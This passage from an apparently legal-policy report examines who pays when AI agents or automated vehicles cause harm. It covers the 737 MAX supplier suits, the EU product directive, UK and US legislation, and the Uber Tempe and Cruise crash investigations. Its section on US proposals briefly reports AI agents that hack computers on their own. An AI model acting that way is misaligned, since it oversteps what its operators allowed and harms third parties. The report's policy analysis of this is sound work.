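The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison for agents with parts from several companies. Its control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down using data from just one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, false data from that sensor made MCAS force two aircraft into repeated dives. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

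Rosemount Aerospace designed and built the sensor, and Rockwell Collins supplied the MCAS software, according to AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 Max crashes*. Aviation.travel's *Boeing 737 Max settlement* adds that the software followed Boeing's specification.

On these facts, Rockwell Collins would have a strong defence to an integration claim, because the comments to section 5 protect a supplier that simply builds what its customer has specified. Rosemount's liability would depend on why the sensor sent false data. A factory flaw could make Rosemount liable for a defective part, but damage in service probably would not. Neither a flaw nor damage explains why one bad reading could put an airliner into a dive. The Federal Aviation Administration later changed how the parts worked together by requiring MCAS to use two sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures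 To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported.

Families of those who died in Ethiopia sued Boeing and both suppliers in a federal court in Chicago, but the judge never had to divide liability among the three companies. In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability for all the compensation the families could prove. The court's *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) ended the exchange of evidence about liability and permanently dismissed the participating families' claims against Rosemount and Rockwell Collins. All but two families had signed the agreement. Boeing also promised not to argue in the compensation trials that anyone else was liable, FlightGlobal reported, and in return it avoided punitive damages.

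The suppliers therefore avoided liability through an agreement, not because a judge had applied section 5 or a jury had found their parts sound. The order covers only the families' claims, so it doesn't show whether Boeing could have asked its suppliers to share the cost.

Samya Stumo's parents continued to pursue the suppliers until March 2025, when Judge Jorge Alonso dismissed those claims along with others against two former Boeing chief executives (Flying's *Boeing Headed to Jury Trial in Criminal Case*). The ground reported in *Boeing's Ex-CEOs, Suppliers Escape 737 Max Family's Claims* (Chiem, 2025) was that the complaint lacked facts about what the executives had known, which did not concern the sensor or the software.

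The agreement spared most families a long technical dispute about which part had failed, but it meant that their lawsuits would produce no further evidence about why the parts had worked together so badly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had already investigated that, and its final report on the 737 MAX (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy in its management and weak federal oversight. An AI company that accepts liability early could also keep a failure out of public view, and there may be no congressional inquiry to investigate it.

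### When a customer changes the model

Customers often change a base model before they use it, which can shift responsibility towards them, whereas a sensor usually reaches the aircraft unchanged from the factory.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the changes a customer can make to a model from slight to extensive. The slightest include writing prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, and having the model consult the customer's documents. Fine-tuning, which trains the model on new data, goes further. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, is the most extensive. They regard every output as a joint product of the developer and the customer, and in their view the customer's share grows the more it changes the model.

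American courts have reached similar conclusions about physical materials. Shell sold a toxic chemical in 30-gallon containers with warnings. Another company reformulated it and sold it to the public in one-gallon containers, one of which broke in a family's garage. A Florida appeals court held in 1982 that Shell had no duty to warn the family. In a 1997 case about breast implants, a federal judge protected a silicone supplier because the implant makers were sophisticated buyers that had substantially changed the material. When a customer has retrained a model, the model's developer can make the same argument, provided it warned the customer about weaknesses it knew of.

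Unlike silicone, a model can be copied exactly, so it is possible to test whether the change caused the failure. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original version and giving it the same task. If the original behaves properly, the fault probably lies in how the customer changed or used the model. One run is weak evidence, though, because most models' outputs vary somewhat between runs. Suppose the original misreads 2 in every 10,000 prescriptions and the tuned version misreads 50. If the tuning did not prevent any of the original's errors, it caused 48 of the 50, so there is a 96 per cent chance that it caused any particular one.

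That figure isn't enough to decide who should pay. The developer may have done the tuning itself, or known that this sort of training makes a model worse at reading numbers and failed to mention it. Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold a developer responsible for risks that arise only from a customer's use, unless its instructions or warnings were inadequate. The test also works only if someone has kept the old model, the prompts and any documents the agent consulted. A developer that retires the old version may lose the best evidence in its own defence.

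In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive makes component manufacturers liable for defective parts, and Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer. In the United States, contracts are likely to determine much of this liability. Kempe advises AI suppliers to prohibit customers from modifying their models and to make customers cover the cost of lawsuits that result from modifications. A small company that tunes a model could then have to pay for an error that the original model would also have made, unless it can compare the two models.

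### When the agent chooses its own parts

Section 5 was written for products whose makers choose the parts in advance. In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan objects that AI agents increasingly choose other agents while they work. A coordinating agent may pass part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's, without any human choosing that combination. A court would have to decide whether the coordinating agent's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified.

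Suppose the prescription agent searches for another agent that can look up a drug's usual dose. It finds one that returns only a number, which is in micrograms according to its documentation. The prescription agent treats the number as milligrams and programs a dose a thousand times too large. The outside agent worked as documented, and nobody at either company decided to connect the two agents.

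The objection is weaker against the coordinating agent's developer than it first appears. Although the developer did not choose this particular outside agent, it let its own agent call unfamiliar ones and act on a number without a unit. A jury could ask whether a list of approved agents, or a rule that rejects numbers without units, would have been a reasonable alternative design, without having to pretend that an engineer had selected the outside agent.

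The doctrine works less well against the outside agent's developer. That developer could hardly have participated in an integration it never knew about, so the patient would have to show that the agent itself was defective. Leaving out the unit might count as a defect, although the developer could cite its documentation. If the outside agent had obtained the number from a third company's agent, the outside agent's developer would be both a supplier and an assembler, and the patient might not even know the third company existed.

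Most claims would therefore end up with the company that built the coordinating agent. That is reasonable if it can pay. *The Buck Stops Here* considers the possibility that the manufacturer is bankrupt and the supplier escapes liability under section 5, but dismisses this risk in most product cases. The risk may be greater with software agents. A carmaker is usually larger than its parts suppliers, but a start-up with a few employees can build an agent on a model from one of the world's richest companies. If a hobbyist connects free software to several online agents, the victim may have no commercial assembler to sue.

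Several agents' mistakes may also combine to cause harm. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) discusses an English principle called material contribution, which can make several careless parties liable for harm they caused together, even if none of them passes the but-for test alone. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, illustrates it with two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, whose combined discharge pushes a river's pollution over a threshold. This could help someone hurt by a chain of agents, but only if they can identify the companies and show that each was careless.

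Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent's developer. She also suggests three ways legislators could allocate liability: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it shows otherwise. The presumption seems the most practical for the patient. Proportional shares depend on the missing records, and joint and several liability could make a minor supplier pay for the whole loss just for being in the chain. The presumption would give the patient one defendant from the start and give that company a reason to record which agents its own agent called. California's AB 316 contains no such presumption.

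## Statutes that name the responsible party in advance

Legislators can decide in advance which party must compensate a victim, and leave that party to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part. The European Union does a version of this for defective products, and Britain does it for self-driving vehicles. Members of the US Congress have proposed several versions for AI, but none has passed.

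### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old law. An agent already on sale could still come under the new law, because a substantial modification creates a new product, even one made through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning.

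Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. Information doesn't count as a product, so these rules don't apply to an e-book that gives the wrong dose of a drug. A chatbot's advice is hard to classify because it is information produced by software. An agent that programs a pill dispenser is an easier case because running the software causes the damage.

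Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so it can't blame the volunteers who wrote the code.

The main responsible party under the directive is the manufacturer, which includes any company that develops a product, sells it under its own name or builds it for its own use. For an AI agent, that will normally be the system provider. Model developers and tool providers are component manufacturers, which are liable if a defect in their component made the finished product defective. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative. The directive does not list deployers that only use another company's agent, whereas the tribunal in *Moffatt* held the deployer liable.

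A manufacturer is responsible only for components whose integration it authorised or consented to. It does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. If a user connects an outside tool to a coding agent and the tool is defective, liability may fall on the tool's maker alone. The rule is harder to apply when an agent on its own initiative finds and calls another company's agent. The system provider could argue that it only made the connection possible, but a court might find that letting the agent choose was a form of authorisation.

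### What the victim has to prove

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. According to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. The warning in the terms of Alice's supplier would therefore give the supplier little protection.

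Several presumptions make proof easier, although the defendant can rebut each of them:

- **Defect:** the court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- **Causation:** once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.
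- **Excessive difficulty:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. This will help claimants a lot in countries where judges normally require near certainty, but only a little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not.

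### A sound model in a faulty scaffold

Suppose a company sells a pill dispenser that uses a scaffold from a small software firm and a base model from a large developer. The model correctly reads a prescription as 0.5 milligrams. The scaffold drops the decimal point when it converts the reading into a command, and the machine dispenses 5 milligrams. The error costs the patient €60,000 in lost earnings and medical bills.

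The patient can sue the dispenser company without knowing any of this. A machine that dispenses ten times the prescribed dose in ordinary use has plainly malfunctioned, so the court should presume a defect. An overdose is also the harm to expect from such a defect. The dispenser company chose to build in the scaffold, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the scaffold came from another firm. No contract term can limit what the company owes the patient.

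The software firm is liable as well. Liability is joint and several, so the patient can collect the whole €60,000 from either company. The model developer's component was sound, so it owes nothing, even if the other two companies are bankrupt. The directive allows a country to set up a compensation scheme for victims who can't collect because the liable companies are bankrupt, but doesn't require one.

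Now suppose the dispenser company had instructed the software firm to send every dose as a whole number. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions. The software firm could use this defence, leaving the dispenser company to pay alone. The directive has no obvious counterpart to the American rule that makes some suppliers of sound parts liable for their role in integrating them into a product. A model developer that helped design the dispenser's faulty workflow might therefore be safer in Europe, at least from this kind of claim.

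Without such an instruction, the dispenser company could pay the patient and then seek the money from the software firm. The directive lets manufacturers waive this right in contracts with small and very small software suppliers, broadly those with fewer than 50 employees. If the dispenser company had waived it, it would bear the full €60,000 for the software firm's mistake.

Even without a waiver, the dispenser company could have a harder case to prove than the patient did. The presumptions apply to people claiming compensation for their own damage, or to someone who has taken over such a claim. Claims between companies follow national law, so the company would probably have to show that the scaffold, and not its own machine, lost the decimal point.

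### Gaps in the directive's coverage

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. If an agent ruins a laptop that a designer uses both for work and for watching films, she can claim for the laptop but not for her clients' files. The directive also excludes pure financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination.

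Most of the software disputes described so far would therefore fail under the directive. PocketOS is a company and lost business data, Moffatt lost only money, and Mobley alleges discrimination. The cyclist, the patient and the families in *Benavides* suffered the kinds of harm it covers. The directive leaves other national claims intact, so a European company in PocketOS's position could still sue in contract or negligence, but without the directive's presumptions.

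In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Victims also need their own country to put the new product rules into national law, which it must do by 9 December 2026. By late summer, Reed Smith counted that three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished. Twelve more had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands seemed likely to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. If a country is late, a victim generally can't enforce the directive itself against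 a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect. A model developer might argue this about a hidden flaw from the model's training. In their national versions, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

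### How the AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act regulates what companies must do before anyone is hurt. It assigns duties to three of the parties behind an agent.

| Party | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell system providers what it can and can't do; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce serious risks | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
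| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, design for human oversight, demonstrate compliance before sale | Originally August 2026, since delayed |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch for problems | Originally August 2026, since delayed |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Axios reports that these rules have not yet taken effect, although enforcement of some other parts of the Act, such as the labelling of AI-generated content, has begun.

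A company can move from one role to another. If a hospital uses a general-purpose assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it turns the assistant into a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. A company also takes on these duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name. Providers must also have written agreements with their component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply.

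The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. It affects lawsuits mainly because breaching one of its mandatory safety rules can trigger a presumption that the product is defective. This route will often be unavailable for software agents, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't normally apply to booking assistants or coding agents. Cars are mostly outside these duties too, because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval rules.

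### Britain's self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 names a responsible party for each role. Before a vehicle can drive itself on British roads, a company must put it forward for authorisation and accept continuing responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. It may be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and competent. Regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle drives badly, and hiding safety information from them is a crime.

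The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the vehicle drives itself, and can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorised entity must answer to the regulator. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed for this runs out. For journeys without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi trip, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with breakdowns and other incidents.

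This immunity would not have protected George McGee, the Tesla driver in *Benavides*, because it applies only to features that can drive safely without a human watching the road, and Autopilot required one. The Act also makes it easier to decide whether the human or the computer was driving, because responsibility shifts at a defined moment. Courts could still have to decide whether the vehicle gave a clear enough warning.

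Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays compensation when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist hit by the delivery van would need to show that the van had at least partly caused the collision, but not that it was defective or that anyone had been careless. Her compensation would fall if she had been careless herself. The insurer could then claim against anyone else liable to her, such as the manufacturer or the supplier of the perception module.

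That second claim could be difficult because British product liability law still follows the EU's 1985 rules, which don't clearly treat software on its own as a product. An insurer suing a software supplier may therefore have to prove negligence, though the cyclist would have her money by then. The scheme is not yet fully in force, and the government has planned to complete it in the second half of 2027.

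### The American proposals

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the main federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable if they misused a system or modified it without authorisation, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the suit if the developer was available and solvent. Liability would therefore fall first on the developer, roughly the reverse of the Air Canada case, in which the deployer was held liable.

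The bill is less clear about which developer pays. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product. The company that trained the base model and the company that wrote the scaffold both seem to fit. If the scaffold failed, the victim might still have to argue over which company supplied the defective product.

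The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would treat the developer of a powerful general-purpose model as its manufacturer. The developer could avoid liability only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompting and connecting the model to a customer's documents would not count as substantial alteration. Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, and could seek contribution from one another. The bill would also void any contract that makes another company in the supply chain cover the developer's liability.

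All of this depends on a court first finding the model defective. In the pill dispenser example, the model was sound, so the patient would seem to have no claim under the bill even though the scaffold was plainly faulty. She might still have a claim because courts would have to consider whether the model supported controls such as human approval of each action. Those controls often sit in the scaffold, and a lawyer could argue that a model released without them was defective. But victims lose much of the benefit of a first payer if they have to argue about the boundary between model and scaffold.

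The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a strict liability bill for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. In its July summary, the institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only a few companies hold the evidence. The bill would therefore remove the need to prove a defect, but only for catastrophic harm, not for an overdose or a deleted database.

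The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October, a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It threatened consequences for those that didn't, but did not specify any (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

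Bessent's aim and the administration's method don't fit together well. Under existing law, victims have mostly had to start with the deployer, not the creator. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it and that "no one could be liable under current law". His warning is most plausible for hacking, because the main US statute requires intent. An injured cyclist has better prospects under ordinary negligence and product liability.

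Two newer proposals respond to agents that break into computers. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to be civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to Stanciuc, the developers' liability would depend on whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), so it could help someone like the cloud provider in Alice's case.

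None of these proposals is law. Senator Peter Welch joined the AI LEAD Act's sponsors in March 2026, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Hawley–Murphy bill faces the same deadline, and Hawley's wish for new rules puts him at odds with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Trahan has published only a draft, and the institute's bills need a legislature to adopt them. State legislators are also divided. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some bills that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

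### Should one party always pay first?

The best argument for a statute naming one party to pay victims first is the cost of finding the fault. Suppose a defective agent costs 1,000 people €2,000 each, and an expert would charge €100,000 to work out which component failed. No individual victim would pay that to recover €2,000. A company that has already paid out €2 million might well pay it, and one investigation would serve all the claims. The company can also buy insurance in advance.

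Naming a first payer helps the injured person only if that payer can pay. Britain has long required motor insurance, and it also checks the authorised entity's finances. The EU's product directive requires neither insurance nor a financial check. If the dispenser company were bankrupt and uninsured, the patient would have to find a supplier whose component was defective, which the scheme was supposed to spare her from doing.

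*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers schemes that compensate people harmed by AI agents without deciding who was at fault. Such a scheme could pay when nobody else can. But if every company paid the same contribution, a careless company would save no money by improving its agent.

The same problem arises if the first payer can't distinguish careful customers from careless ones. Suppose there are 1,000 firms like the one whose agent had a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $500,000 loss, or 0.1 per cent if an employee approved each deletion. Half of them require approval, and the losses fall on outsiders. The expected loss is $500 a year for each careful firm and $5,000 for each careless one. If the model developer has to pay for all of it and charges every firm the average, each pays $2,750. A careless firm then has no reason to spend $2,000 a year on approvals,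 although they would prevent $4,500 in expected losses.

The developer could fix this by charging careful firms less or by recovering money from careless ones. To do either, the developer must know how each customer runs its agents. A system provider is more likely to know this because it writes the scaffold and often controls the approval settings.

That makes the system provider a better default for most software agents than the model developer, although some experts favor the developer. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with companies that host or deploy a model sharing it when their choices contribute to the harm. Her view is persuasive when the model does something no customer could have anticipated or blocked, but less so for the pill dispenser, where the model read the dose correctly. The model developer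 may also be the only company worth suing if a hobbyist built the agent.

Statutes can name the responsible party in advance more easily for cars than for AI agents. Cars have registration plates and compulsory insurance, they do damage mostly by hitting things, and a regulator can require one company to take responsibility before the vehicle goes on the road. An agent that a deployer assembles in an afternoon has none of these features. A legislature could start with agents that can injure people, such as those that control vehicles or medical equipment, and leave commercial losses to contracts for now. The EU's directive already comes close to drawing that line through the losses it excludes.

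Paying quickly also has a drawback for the public, because the cause of the failure may never come out in court, as in the 737 MAX lawsuits. Britain's Act addresses this by providing for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Their job is to find out what happened and reduce the risk of it happening again. The Act expressly excludes deciding who was to blame from that job.

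## What vehicle crash investigations found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, has long investigated the causes of aircraft, train and road vehicle crashes without deciding who was to blame. It recommends changes but can't enforce them. It advises several bodies, including NHTSA, the road-safety regulator responsible for recalls. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman writes that NHTSA has often failed to respond satisfactorily to the Board's recommendations, including two that followed a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

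By April 2026 the Board had finished only two investigations of automated driving systems, one of the Tempe crash and one involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. It has also investigated driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise. Other evidence comes from recall reports and a review paid for by a robotaxi company.

### What a jury may see

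In its crash reports, the NTSB states a "probable cause" and usually lists contributing causes. These findings differ from liability because the Board doesn't ask whether anyone breached a legal duty or divide fault into percentages. It can name a cause for which nobody would have to pay damages, such as a state's weak oversight of testing.

Under section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, neither side in a lawsuit for damages over a crash can use any part of the Board's report on it as evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) explains that Congress wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits and prevent it from influencing them too much.

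The bar probably also helps investigators get information. The NTSB brings in companies whose products or employees were involved as parties to an investigation, so that it can collect facts quickly. These companies may also propose a probable cause. If jurors could read the Board's conclusion, the companies would have much more reason to contest it and less reason to volunteer data.

The regulations treat the investigators' own factual reports differently, stating that no statute bars them from a trial and that the Board does not object to their use. An investigator can also testify about facts that are not reasonably available elsewhere, but only in a deposition or written answers, and may not offer opinions. In a damages suit over the Tempe crash, jurors could therefore have seen when the car detected the pedestrian. The plaintiff would have needed her own expert to explain why it didn't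 brake, and nobody could have told the jurors what the Board concluded.

Judges have disagreed about how much of a Board report this rule excludes. One federal court admitted a report after removing the passages on probable cause, but another called that reasoning flawed in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991). The statute's wording, "no part of a report", seems to support the stricter reading.

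### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system hit and killed her. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data that Uber supplied.

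| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | None; the car was travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane | None |
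| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, and the trouble began with the software that predicted her path. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. Each time it switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", it therefore treated Herzberg, who had been walking steadily across the road, as if she had just appeared. The system treated unknown objects as stationary. When it classified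 her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it assumed that she would travel along her lane like other traffic.

Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have solved the problem immediately, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

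Uber had also limited how the car could respond to emergencies. If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits, the system held off for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The system didn't warn the operator when the delay began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within the limits when the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

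The logged speeds show roughly which of these choices mattered most. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was just over 70 feet from Herzberg. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 70 feet if the brakes had reached full force at once. Because brakes take time to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit her, but at low speed. But Uber's limits made braking build up gradually and capped it at 0.71 g. Within those limits, removing the one-second pause would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph.

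A correct prediction would have helped far more. If the system had detected 2.5 seconds before impact that she was crossing, the car could have stopped within Uber's limits in about 140 feet, with about 155 available. A lawyer who blamed only the pause would therefore have trouble proving but-for causation. The lawyer would have a better case blaming the discarded tracking history, although nobody can be certain what the software would have predicted with that history.

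The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The classifier misidentified Herzberg, but engineers expect such errors, particularly in an experimental system. The prediction software and the emergency logic both followed their rules. An investigator who tested each part only against its specification could have passed them all. The worst weakness was between classification and prediction, because changing an object's label erased evidence that the prediction software needed.

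### The safety system that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said that Volvo's and Uber's radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the test itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have done worse on a real road. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary safety feature already in the car could have saved her life.

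The arrangement resembles the press line in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu*, which ran only with a light curtain switched off. Volvo could similarly argue that it supplied a sound component and that Uber made the finished vehicle dangerous. A plaintiff would reply that Volvo enabled Uber to build the car so that its safety features switched off, which might count as substantial participation in the integration. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking features available while its own system was driving. It also changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

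### Who took the blame

The Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but it recorded no interaction from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. She looked down for 34 per cent of the half-hour that the car had been moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. The Board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

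The Board found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed recordings from cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road. Vasquez had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. The Board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes.

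Arizona prosecuted the operator but not the company. In March 2019, before the Board had published its findings, a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber did compensate members of Herzberg's family, with whom it settled within two weeks of the crash.

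The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". In her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people often blame an automated system's failure on a human who had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

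Elish's idea fits the Tempe crash only partly. Vasquez could have braked at any time, and watching the road was her job, so some of the blame was hers. But she had no control over the decisions to remove the second operator, disable Volvo's brakes or withhold an alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had made one person's attention the last safeguard against known weaknesses in its software, and people are bad at watching for rare failures. Elish's idea explains the uneven punishment better than it explains the crash, which might not have happened if either Vasquez or Uber had done better.

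### The Cruise robotaxi that drove on

A robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 with no operator in the car. The driver of a Nissan hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but ran into her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

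Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and published Exponent's review in January 2024. Exponent found that the system had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. The system was designed to move the car to the roadside after some minor collisions, because this is safer than blocking a lane. That manoeuvre would have been reasonable after the side impact it had identified, but was dangerous after the actual collision. A side camera still showed the woman's legs, but the system did not correctly identify or track her. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

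The Cruise crash was closer to a failure in one module than the Tempe crash was, because the collision detector produced a wrong result that led to a wrong action. But the design also let the vehicle act on that result alone, without first establishing where the pedestrian was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision.

Fault is easier to divide here than in many crashes. The Nissan's driver caused the first impact and arguably the second, since the robotaxi had little time to react. The dragging was a separate event that Cruise's software could have prevented by keeping the car still.

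The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its response, found poor leadership and serious failures in its dealings with regulators. Employees had played video of the crash in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a faulty connection, and had not pointed out that the car dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the month of the crash. In November 2024, the company admitted that it had filed a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Unlike Uber, Cruise faced criminal consequences as a company, but they were for omissions in a report rather than for how its car drove.

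### Waymo and the school buses

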